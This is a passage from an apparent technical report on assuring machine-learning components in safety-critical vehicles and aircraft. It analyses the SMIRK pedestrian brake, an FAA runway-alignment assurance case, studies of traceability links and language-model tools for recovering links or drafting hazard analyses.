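In 2014, Leveson and colleagues reworked the wheel-brake example from ARP 4761, a civil aircraft safety process that includes functional hazard analysis. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson's group concluded that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) agreed that traditional methods miss important hazards, especially those involving how operators use a system, but warned against drawing broad conclusions from one reworked example.

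Ladkin writes that if so many papers show a traditional method missing something, engineers who rely on it are very likely to risk missing things too. He finds this more reasonable than the common response to such studies, which is that almost anyone can improve a method enough to get better results on a chosen example. But STPA can also miss problems. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson used a different technique on an example from Leveson's own book and found problems that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then found others that Jackson seemed to have missed. A second analysis can benefit from a fresh look as well as from a better method, so finding more hazards does not by itself show which method is better, either in these cases or in the helicopter study.

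Ladkin thinks engineers could improve considerably on current practice without learning a new model of accidents. He wants them to add completeness checks to the methods they already use. A simple check on the Navy's exercise would be to list every learned component and confirm that each has a row in the analysis. This would have exposed the missing row for the controller that adjusts the robots' speeds. It would not have revealed that an operator might approve an old picture, because the operator's beliefs are not on the list.

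## Two civil systems traced to a neural network: emergency braking and runway alignment

Two civil projects come closer than any of the military examples so far to tracing a hazard all the way to a trained image network with published test results. SMIRK is a Swedish emergency brake that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. Its developers published the whole chain from the safety requirement to the test results, along with the code and the images. The other project concerns a system that would keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. A team led from GE Aerospace analysed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assuming that a failure could be catastrophic.

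### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's developers followed a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. *Requirements.* They translate these into requirements on the model's performance and on its robustness to varied input.
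3. *Data.* They write requirements for the data, then produce three separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. *Learning.* Developers train the model and test it on the internal set.
5. *Verification.* Other people test the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model, test the whole system, and monitor it in use.

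Each stage ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. After a failure at one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. New failures found in the model are reported to the analysts responsible for the whole system.

AMLAS starts after the hazard analysis. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, and the safety case lists their correctness as an assumption. A flow-down like the Navy's would have to supply those requirements.

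The second stage is the hardest to do well. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a component and the explicit requirements that engineers can build and test against. In their example, "identify pedestrians" becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around each person be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. This gives engineers something to measure, since they can't measure risk directly on a model. Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30, but a simple accuracy score counts each as one mistake.

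### From a collision to a percentage

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to their emergency brake. They kept its operating conditions very simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. They warn against using it in a real vehicle.

The car's radar first detects an object and calculates the time to a collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, and two further checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

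In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team called "ghost braking". This can be fatal too, and the driver can't counteract it. The requirements address both hazards:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
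| Component ("if") | Identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision. |
| Component ("only if") | Reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. |
| Performance | Find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres. |
| Data | Include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, and from standing still to running at 15 km/h. |

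Other performance requirements limit false detections, repeated misses, position errors and processing time. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range.

The team wrote 20 data requirements and drew a matrix to link them to the requirements on the component. The matrix has columns for only 19 of them. It omits the requirement that the data include negative examples, meaning pictures of things that are not pedestrians.

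The data are weakest in their examples of objects that are not people. A script places every object in the simulated countryside, and the only ones besides people are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. A network trained on these pictures might mistake a deer or a road sign for a person, and tests on similar pictures would not reveal the error. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard how to specify negative examples for simulated data as an open question.

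### The pictures and the results

The simulator had eight human figures. Each appeared in 616 scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at different speeds, angles and distances. The developers trained the network, a standard object detector with about 7.5 million parameters, on three of the figures and tested it on two others. Engineers from a partner company, who had not worked on the network, then ran the final tests on the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

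The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the system ignores detections that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces ghost braking but makes the system miss more people. The team set it at 0.448, which kept false detections within the limit on the development data.

These are the results of the final tests, with and without the monitor that rejects unfamiliar input:

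| Measure | Limit in the results | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produces too many false detections, but with the monitor it passes every test. Borg and colleagues therefore conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

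The last row doesn't support that conclusion. The requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 per cent may contain two or more, but the team tested against a limit of 3 per cent. With the monitor, the component passes the test but fails the requirement. A matrix showing only that the requirement had a test would not reveal this difference.

The percentage in the first row is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all pictures, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect network would have scored only about 96 per cent. Of the pictures that did contain a person, the network and monitor together got about 98 per cent right. The number of misses that the 93 per cent limit allows therefore depends on how many empty pictures the test set contains.

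The team then tested the complete system in the simulator. In 25 encounters with pedestrians, the car started braking at the first opportunity every time, and in 13 encounters with geometric shapes it never braked. It still hit the pedestrian in two cases. In one, a person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at 58 km/h, almost its original speed. No brake could have prevented the collision from that distance. Both cases count as passes because the system requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision, so the test result depends heavily on how that top-level requirement is worded.

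### What the monitor costs

SMIRK's monitor, which the team calls a safety cage, combines conventional common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly, with a second neural network. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the picture of the detected object and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained on the same figures as the detector, it should rebuild similar figures well and unfamiliar objects badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the monitor rejects the object and the car doesn't brake.

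Within 80 metres, the monitor cut the number of pictures with false detections from 330 to 23. It also raised the number with missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra for each picture it cleared of false detections. About half of the original false detections were badly fitted boxes around real children, for whom the car should brake.

Nearly all the extra misses involved the construction worker, who was the adult male figure in the final tests. Misses of the adult male figure rose from 54 pictures to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. If the worker appeared at that range as often as the child did, the system missed him in about 9 per cent of those pictures, which is above the 7 per cent limit even though the average was 3.2 per cent.

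Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group and don't discuss the worker. The monitor may have rejected him because his clothes differed from those of the three figures used to train it. The car braked in all four full-system tests that included him, so the problem may affect only some positions. It is still a concern because road workers are often near traffic.

Under SMIRK's rule, once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the encounter. One bad picture could therefore leave a pedestrian without automatic braking, and a miss rate per picture doesn't reflect that risk.

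The team chose not to brake when in doubt because, in its hazard analysis, a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) gives a pedestrian example with the opposite choice, in which the car stops immediately when the monitor detects an anomaly. In that design, a monitor that flagged construction workers as anomalies would cause unnecessary stops instead of missed people. A safety analyst therefore has to know what the system does after an alarm before deciding whether a monitor reduces the risk.

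The monitor's input also matters. The team first gave it the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but not for telling a cone from a person, because the background outweighed the difference. The final version uses only the area around the detected object. A real car might need both, since the whole-image version could reveal that the car had left the conditions it was designed for.

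Later researchers have used the case mainly as a reference. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a paper on driving models that combine vision, language and action, cites SMIRK alongside safety arguments for a small self-driving vehicle trained by reinforcement learning and for highly automated driving. Another team could also use SMIRK's published pictures and code to test the monitor on more types of clothing.

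Companies in the project were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, so the team removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what from the public record. A reader can trace a requirement to a test but often can't tell which company made a particular decision. An investigator would need that information if the system were used on a real car.

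### Three properties for an aircraft system

Civil aviation gives each function a design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, published by the FAA in July 2026) uses a hypothetical level A system to test a way of arguing that a neural network is safe.

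The argument uses three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit:

- *Intent:* the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- *Correctness:* the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity:* anything in the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

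For each property, Paul and colleagues list premises that engineers must support with evidence. Intent covers the development data as well as the requirements. Correctness covers the training process and two rounds of verification, one on the trained network and one on the version installed in the target computer. As in AMLAS, the people who verify the network must use different data from the people who develop it.

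Innocuity is the most difficult property to show. In ordinary software, a reviewer who finds a function that no requirement mentions can delete it or show that it is harmless. Nobody can sort a network's weights this way, so Paul and colleagues ask engineers to list every way the component could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to address each one. A wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen picture counts as a failure.

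Paul and colleagues reason that once requirements cover every failure on their list, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list is complete. They acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems and describe their list as incomplete.

### From lost steering to the training data

The proposed system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each sends pictures to its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

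Paul and colleagues identified failures at three levels, all of which they rated catastrophic:

| Level | Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The aircraft loses its steering or steers wrongly | The flight management system announces a failure if all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles |
| Perception units | They give no correction data, or misleading data | Each unit computes the angle between the aircraft and the centre line |
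| Network | It misjudges a slightly distorted picture, or receives nothing because the filter blocks an unusual one | The training data include all known variations that could affect the output |

An analyst can follow this chain from an aircraft leaving the runway to a distorted picture missing from the training data. But the requirements don't set an accuracy for the network, and they omit one of its two outputs, the distance from the centre line. A network that estimates the angle perfectly but puts the aircraft ten metres from its true position could still meet them.

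Another weakness of the requirement on the training data is that a tester would find it hard to check, because it does not list the known variations or give a range for any of them. A usable version might require pictures with the camera tilted by up to 3 degrees, with rain on the lens, and with rubber marks across the centre line. Paul and colleagues label the requirement "derived", which in civil aviation means that it does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. They link it instead to the hazard of misleading correction data. They treat the requirement as an illustration and leave its quality outside the scope of their work.

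### Night landings and three similar networks

The example uses a small public network and simulated pictures from Stanford University. The pictures show one runway at an airport in Washington state, seen from the right wing of a light aircraft. To keep the network simple enough for a tool that proves properties of networks, its creators cropped each picture, removed the colour and reduced it to 8 by 16 pixels. If the first layer just holds those 128 pixels, the network has about 2,300 adjustable numbers, compared with SMIRK's 7.5 million.

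Its creators trained it on 179,327 pictures taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. They then measured its average squared error on 26,396 test pictures:

| Conditions | Error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The figures combine the errors in distance and angle. If the units are metres and degrees, the night result could mean a typical error of about 4 metres in position, 4 degrees in angle, or a mix of both. A safety engineer would need separate figures, and would want the largest errors as well as the average. A network that is usually within half a metre but occasionally wrong by 20 metres could have a low average error and still send an aircraft off the runway.

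The night result also raises doubts about relying on three perception units. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, just as fog affects both of the supply truck's sensors. Networks trained on similar pictures could then make similar mistakes. The available pictures come from only one of the three camera positions, so they can't show whether this would happen.

If all three units gave the same wrong angle, the flight management system would detect no disagreement and announce no failure. The same could happen if two units shared an error and outvoted the third. Paul and colleagues present redundancy as one simple way to catch a wrong answer, but they don't say how far apart the estimates must be to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees off the centre line drifts sideways by about a metre every second. Over the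 ten cycles before the announcement, it would drift about 1 metre at ten cycles per second, or about 10 metres at one cycle per second.

The stated requirement ends with the announcement, but the pilot or the aircraft must then act on it. Paul and colleagues consider one version of the system with a pilot who can take over and another with no human supervision. In the second version, the aircraft would need its own safe response, such as braking in a straight line or steering by another sensor.

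The input filter has the same problem as SMIRK's monitor. Blocking an unusual picture prevents a possible wrong answer but leaves the unit with no answer. If glare made all three filters block their pictures, the aircraft would lose its visual guidance, which is another catastrophic failure on the list. SMIRK can leave the decision to the driver, but a pilotless aircraft has nobody to take over.

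The report therefore provides a structure for an argument, with very little of the evidence needed to complete it. Paul and colleagues say that several questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the approach. Engineers still need to know how to:

- define an abnormal picture precisely enough to build a filter
- estimate how often a network fails, as they do for ordinary sensors
- test whether the data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet
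- detect a network's failures reliably during operation.

The second question is especially important at level A. For large airliners, regulators expect fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even if a network made no dangerous error on 26,396 independent test pictures, engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate was below about one in 8,800 pictures. Redundant networks can close some of that gap, but only to the extent that they fail independently.

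### The aviation standard still to come

Under existing aviation standards, engineers refine requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its systems, then into high-level software requirements, and finally into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Paul and colleagues explain that for a neural network, the algorithm it learns from its training data takes the place of those low-level requirements. Nobody writes that algorithm down, so there are no written low-level requirements.

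A joint American and European committee has worked since 2019 on a standard for this problem, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE. The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At the time, it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. Paul and colleagues' July 2026 report doesn't list the standard among its references and relies on older standards for the conventional parts of the aircraft.

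The standard will need supporting documents, which EUROCAE has scheduled for June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the method used for the Navy robots' timing.

### Where the numbers come from

Both projects trace requirements from a hazard to a network, but most of the numbers along the way don't come from a calculation of risk. Many of SMIRK's requirements are adapted from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, a study of a self-driving car approaching a crossing in a British town. The main figures have quite different origins:

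| Figure | Used for | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Distance at which the car at the crossing must identify pedestrians | Calculated from speed and braking |
| 4 seconds | Time to collision at which SMIRK checks for a pedestrian | Taken from an earlier system, then checked against braking distances |
| 93 per cent | SMIRK's detection accuracy | Taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance |
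| 50 centimetres | Permitted error in a pedestrian's position | Judged to be a sufficient margin |
| 10 cycles | Disagreement between the aircraft's perception units | No calculation given |

Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h every second when it brakes comfortably, and conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop. On those assumptions, the car would stop in three seconds, averaging 30 km/h, and travel only 25 metres. Their figure is the distance the car would cover in three seconds without slowing down. The longer distance makes the requirement safer, and the extra 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to process the picture and decide, but they don't give that as the reason.

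A figure taken from one system can mean something different in another. Gauerhof and colleagues accept one missed picture in five from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, because a later part of the system ignores changes that last a single picture. SMIRK uses the same ratio at ten pictures a second, so five pictures cover half a second instead of a sixth. At 70 km/h, the car travels almost 10 metres in that time instead of about 3.

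The 93 per cent figure is harder to defend. Hawkins and colleagues include it in an example performance requirement, without a calculation to support it. Borg and colleagues say they validated it, first in a feasibility study and later in their system tests. Those tests show that SMIRK can reach 93 per cent and that it brakes in the chosen scenarios, but not that a car that only just reached 93 per cent would be safe enough.

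A calculation from risk would start with an acceptable accident rate. AMLAS expects the safety analysts for the whole system to supply one, for example from the record of an existing system, from standards or from the views of experts and users. SMIRK's system requirement contains no such rate. Suppose the car's maker accepts one collision in 100 million kilometres because the brake missed a pedestrian, and one because of ghost braking. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

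The car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once every 100,000 kilometres, or 1,000 times in 100 million kilometres. The driver fails to react in 1 per cent of these encounters, so ten depend on the automatic brake. The brake can fail in one of those ten and still meet the target.

The car's radar also reports a harmless object on a collision course every 10 kilometres, or 10 million times in the same distance. If one unnecessary stop in 100 causes a crash, the system can make 100 such stops, or one for every 100,000 harmless objects. Under these assumptions, the limit on unnecessary stops must be 10,000 times stricter than the limit on missed pedestrians. This supports the SMIRK team's decision to favour the driver when in doubt, but it also suggests that a few hundred pictures of cubes and pyramids are far too little evidence that the car won't brake for harmless objects.

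The engineers would still have to convert a limit per encounter into a limit per picture, and SMIRK's camera takes 40 pictures in four seconds. As with the two networks compared for the supply truck, the result depends on whether the misses are scattered or fall on the same people. A network that missed the same 7 per cent of people in every picture would use up most of the permitted one in ten. The engineers can find out how the misses are distributed only by measuring a trained network, so they can't finish the calculation from the top down before they have one.

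## What traceability is for, and what studies of it have found

SMIRK's developers tested one requirement against a limit of 3 per cent, although the requirement allowed only 1 per cent. An outsider can find this mistake because the team published the requirement, the test and the link between them. Such links take time to write and more time to keep correct. Most of the evidence that they are worth the effort comes from ordinary software.

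### Four uses of a trace link

Engineers use trace links to check that every hazard has a requirement that addresses it. NASA's rule on two-way traceability, *SWE-052*, requires projects to link their software requirements to the system's hazards. A search of the supply truck's records for unlinked hazards might show that nobody has written a requirement for "the parked truck rolls downhill".

Engineers can follow the links upwards, from code to requirements, to find code that no requirement covers, which NASA calls an orphan. Suppose the truck's software includes a command that releases the brakes so that mechanics can push the truck around a workshop. If the command has no link to a requirement, the team has to decide whether anyone needs it. They can delete it, or keep it and add a requirement that it work only when a mechanic has plugged in a service key.

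Links also help an engineer find what a change affects. If the Army wants the truck to carry heavier loads, its brakes may slow it by only 3 metres per second every second instead of 4. The engineer follows the link from the brakes to the stopping distance and recalculates it. The truck now needs 7.9 metres to stop, plus the required gap of 2 metres. The 10 metres in the software is still enough, but with only about 8 centimetres to spare.

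A review board can use the same links to check the programme's claims for itself. If the programme claims that the truck stops for people at dusk, the board can trace the claim to the test record and check whether the pictures were taken at dusk or all at noon.

Different uses of traceability need different links. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on research at a large telecommunications company, explains that links from requirements to tests are used to measure coverage, while links from code to tests help engineers analyse changes. A project that keeps only one kind of link may be unable to do the other task.

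Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined ten submissions from manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration and found that traceability information is often weak. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, describes missing links, redundant links, and links at the wrong level of detail. A reviewer would learn very little, for example, from a link between "brake for people" and a module of 20,000 lines. Rempel adds that projects rarely plan their links and often create them as an afterthought.

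### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is built like a safety case, but its claim need not be about safety. A small part of one for the truck might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the depot road in daylight, the truck does not hit people. |
| Argument | To hit someone, the truck must miss them with both its camera and its range finder, or detect them and fail to stop. The evidence makes each of these unlikely enough. |
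| Evidence | Test results for the camera's network and for the range finder, and timed brake tests with a full load |

Trace links connect each safety claim to the hazard it addresses, and each piece of evidence to a requirement and the version of the system tested. They can't provide the argument that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a safety case could have a valid link to a good test result for each of two sensors and still be wrong because it assumes the sensors fail independently, when fog can blind both at once.

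*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, proposes basing the approval of military AI on assurance cases. Every system would have the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its life it achieves what its users intend without unacceptable risk. Developers would then break this claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each one needs.

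The framework has three phases. In the first, developers describe the mission, the system and its AI components, then write the claims and an assurance plan. In the second, they repeatedly test and improve the system until the people responsible accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, operators and developers monitor it, control changes to it, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Kapusta and colleagues say that retraining is a change programmes will often have to manage.

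They start from the mission, as the Navy's exercise did, but they define harm more broadly than the military standard does and include damage to the mission itself. They also want one case to combine the work of offices that usually operate separately. In their example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable and a security team looks for known weaknesses in its software, but neither checks whether an enemy could design a pattern that makes the robot's AI steer dangerously.

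The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and lets the developer choose the hazard analysis. Each programme also defines the events that trigger a reassessment, so a programme under pressure could decide that retraining is a minor change. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use the process.

### Experiments with and without links

The best-known evidence that trace links help comes from a controlled experiment, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015). The 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, half of the tasks with links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on their programming skill.

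With traceability links, participants were 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. Because the researchers controlled who had links and for which tasks, the difference is much more likely to be due to the links than to the participants' ability.

The experiment doesn't show whether links save more time than they take to create, because the participants received them ready-made. If a task takes 40 minutes without links, links would save a little under 10 minutes. If the team spent 200 hours creating them, developers would have to complete 1,250 such tasks to recover that time. In safety work, the extra correct solutions could easily be worth more than the time, but the experiment didn't measure accidents or hazards. It also didn't test what happens when some links are wrong.

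Rempel and Mäder then studied medium-sized and large open-source projects, as Mäder (2015) describes in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*. They scored how well each component's existing links supported a development activity and compared the score with the component's number of defects. The two were significantly related. The study has the advantage of using links that real teams had made and maintained, faults included.

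Mäder concludes that traceability improves quality, but this study alone can't establish that. A careful developer may both keep good links and write good code, and a simple component is easier to link and has fewer places for defects. The defect counts could also be misleading, because researchers commonly assign a bug to a component by searching developers' notes for the bug's number. A developer who leaves out the numbers would then seem to have fewer bugs as well as fewer links, which would hide some of the benefit of traceability. The experiment makes a causal effect more believable, and the open-source study suggests that the effect may hold outside the laboratory.

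A third study is closer to safety work. In *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014) asked inspectors to judge whether a design met its safety requirements. Their software used trace links to cut a large design model down to the fragment relevant to one requirement. Inspectors who had the fragments needed significantly less effort, made more correct decisions and felt more certain of them. The study did not test the links separately from the fragments, so some of the benefit may have come from having less to read.

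### Tracing a network to its data

All three studies concern designs or code that a person can read. In the first two, links lead developers to something they can understand and change. For a trained network, a link usually leads to a version of a data set, a file of weights or a test result. A developer who learns that version 12 of the network was trained on version 7 of the images still doesn't know why it missed a crouching soldier. No one in these experiments had to repair a network, so the figures for speed and correctness may not apply to that task.

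Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, try to make the link more informative by tracing individual training examples. Their software, FG-Trac, records what happens to each example from its arrival to the end of training. At chosen points during training, called checkpoints, it also estimates how much each example helps or hinders a particular answer:

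influence of example *j* on answer *i* = sum over the checkpoints of (gradient for *i*) · (gradient for *j*)

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how a small increase in that weight would change the network's error. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient for the crouching soldier is (2, −1). A training picture with the gradient (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5, so learning from it also reduces the error on the soldier. A picture with the gradient (−1, 2) scores −2 − 2 = −4, so learning from it increases that error. An engineer who looked at the pictures with the most negative scores might find soldiers mislabelled as bushes.

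FG-Trac also combines its records into a short digital fingerprint and stores this on a blockchain, so that any later change to a record can be detected. In tests that included two medical data sets, the tracing did not reduce the accuracy of the models. But the fingerprint protects only what the software recorded, so if somebody labelled a soldier as a bush before the data arrived, the record will still contain the wrong label. The influence scores are estimates, and a high score doesn't mean that the network meets a requirement.

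Most public models lack even basic records of their origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 7.1 per cent list their training data in the site's standard fields, and 29.6 per cent list the model they were built from. Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody uses, since fewer than 8 per cent have received a "like". Still, a contractor who builds a truck's detector on a public model may be unable to trace that model's history before the download.

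Documentation can look complete and still lack useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines about 97,500 machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Every required field was present, but information about limitations was weak or missing. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports a similar gap in 100 sets of data set documentation. Instructions for use were the most common item, but there was very little information about how people had produced the data or would maintain them. A safety analyst needs to know how the data were produced to judge whether they resemble conditions on the road.

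### What retraining does to the links

When a programmer changes one function in hand-written code, an engineer can use traceability links to choose which tests to repeat. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so engineers can't safely rely on any of its earlier test results.

Suppose the truck's developers retrain the network to work better at night and test both versions on 10,000 pictures of people, including 500 of people crouching. The old version misses 100 people, five of them crouching, while the new one misses 70, 20 of them crouching. Overall accuracy has risen from 99.0 to 99.3 per cent, but the miss rate for crouching people has also risen, from 1 to 4 per cent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against releasing an update merely because its average score has improved, and notes that a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure. *Towards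 Safe World Models* (2026) likewise notes that a model's successful adaptation is not evidence that it is still safe.

Some of the chain does survive. For the truck, an engineer might sort the links like this:

| Link | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard to system requirement | Still valid if the mission is the same |
| Requirement to description of the data | Still valid if the truck works in the same conditions |
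| Description to data set | Check the new pictures against the description |
| Network requirement to test result | Stale until testers repeat the test on the new version |
| Speed limiter to its own test | Still valid if the limiter and its inputs are unchanged |

Some tests are easier to repeat than others. A computer can run thousands of stored pictures through a network quickly, but brake trials with dummies need a track and a crew. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes attaching an estimated cost to each piece of evidence, so that after a change engineers can plan which pieces to regenerate automatically and which to redo by hand. If the developers keep retraining until the network passes the same 3,000 stored pictures, they are in effect using those pictures for training, and passing gradually becomes weaker evidence of how the network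 will perform on the road.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update may need only local checks if the component still meets its contract with the rest of the system, but researchers have yet to develop principled rules for deciding when local checks are enough. Much depends on what the contract covers. The retrained truck in the platoon sent the same messages and braked just as hard as before, but it stopped for shadows more often, which made it dangerous to follow. Checking the truck against its contract would have revealed this only if the contract limited false stops.

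Software for managing links doesn't necessarily detect stale ones. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, present VNVSPEC, a free tool that connects requirements for AI systems to test results. Automated tests produce new evidence each time they run, but evidence from other sources, such as a hardware trial, never expires. The tool also doesn't flag a link when the item at one end changes. Its standard connectors for neural networks record a pass without checking the acceptance criteria, so a team that doesn't write that check itself could get a full set of passes for a network that nobody has assessed. Arief and colleagues disclose these gaps and plan to limit the age of evidence.

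One remedy for stale test results would be to store a fingerprint of the network's weights with each result. The software could compare it with the fingerprint of the network on the truck and mark the result as stale if the two differ. The engineers would then know that the network had changed, but they would still have to rerun the tests to learn whether it had become worse.

### Language models that find links or draft the analysis

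Since people rarely keep links complete, researchers have tried to recover them automatically. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, gave eight language models pairs of texts from an aerospace project, each pair consisting of a requirement and a piece of the design, and asked whether the design fulfilled the requirement. Precision is the share of the proposed links that are right, and recall is the share of the true links that the model finds. For a project with 100 true links, some of the results would work out as follows:

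| Model and method | Precision | Recall | True links missed | False links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompt written for it | 46% | 67% | 33 | 79 |
| GPT-4o mini, two varied examples in the prompt | about 40% | 82% | 18 | about 120 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompt written for another model | 15% | 78% | 22 | 442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt written for another model | 100% | 6% | 94 | 0 |

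The precision in the second row follows from that method's recall and combined score. In the last row, the word "directly" in the prompt seems to have made the model reject almost every pair. With its own prompt, the model's recall rose to 39 per cent.

All eight models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better. Alturayeif and colleagues expect analysts to review the proposed links in any case. Analysts can remove false links fairly easily, since each one is on the list, but the review is much less useful for finding the 18 or 33 links that the model missed. Missed links matter more for safety, because they can cause somebody to overlook a test that should be repeated after a change.

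Measuring how many links were missed requires a complete list of the true links, which few projects have. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) therefore gives no recall and reports only how good the top five suggestions were. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026) uses a better list, in which people had checked the links among 535 requirements, components and tests from six car systems, including emergency braking.

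A recovered link also means something different from one an engineer records. An engineer who links the braking code to the 10-metre requirement has ideally checked the code against it, whereas a language model that proposes the same link has judged from the two texts alone, possibly years after the work was done. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that every recovery method works after the fact, and proposes making the links part of the code as programmers write it. This could keep the links up to date for the software that programmers write for a truck, but there is nowhere to put them in a neural network's weights.

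Language models can also draft the hazard analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy when models completed parts of real STPA analyses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that applies STPA to itself. The analysis lists 156 unsafe commands and links each to a hazard, a safety constraint and a way of verifying that constraint.

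That perfect record reflects the tool's design. Ordinary software creates a slot for every possible unsafe command, then a constraint for each slot that the model fills. The model marked none of the 156 slots as inapplicable, so it may have filled some where there was no real danger. Only 75.6 per cent of the constraints cite a reference that a reader can check. When the researchers had models from five companies analyse hardware systems, the most thorough model produced over three times as much as the least thorough. Each of those analyses could have complete links, so a review board could not use completeness to identify the hazards a model had missed.

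### Complete links to the wrong requirement

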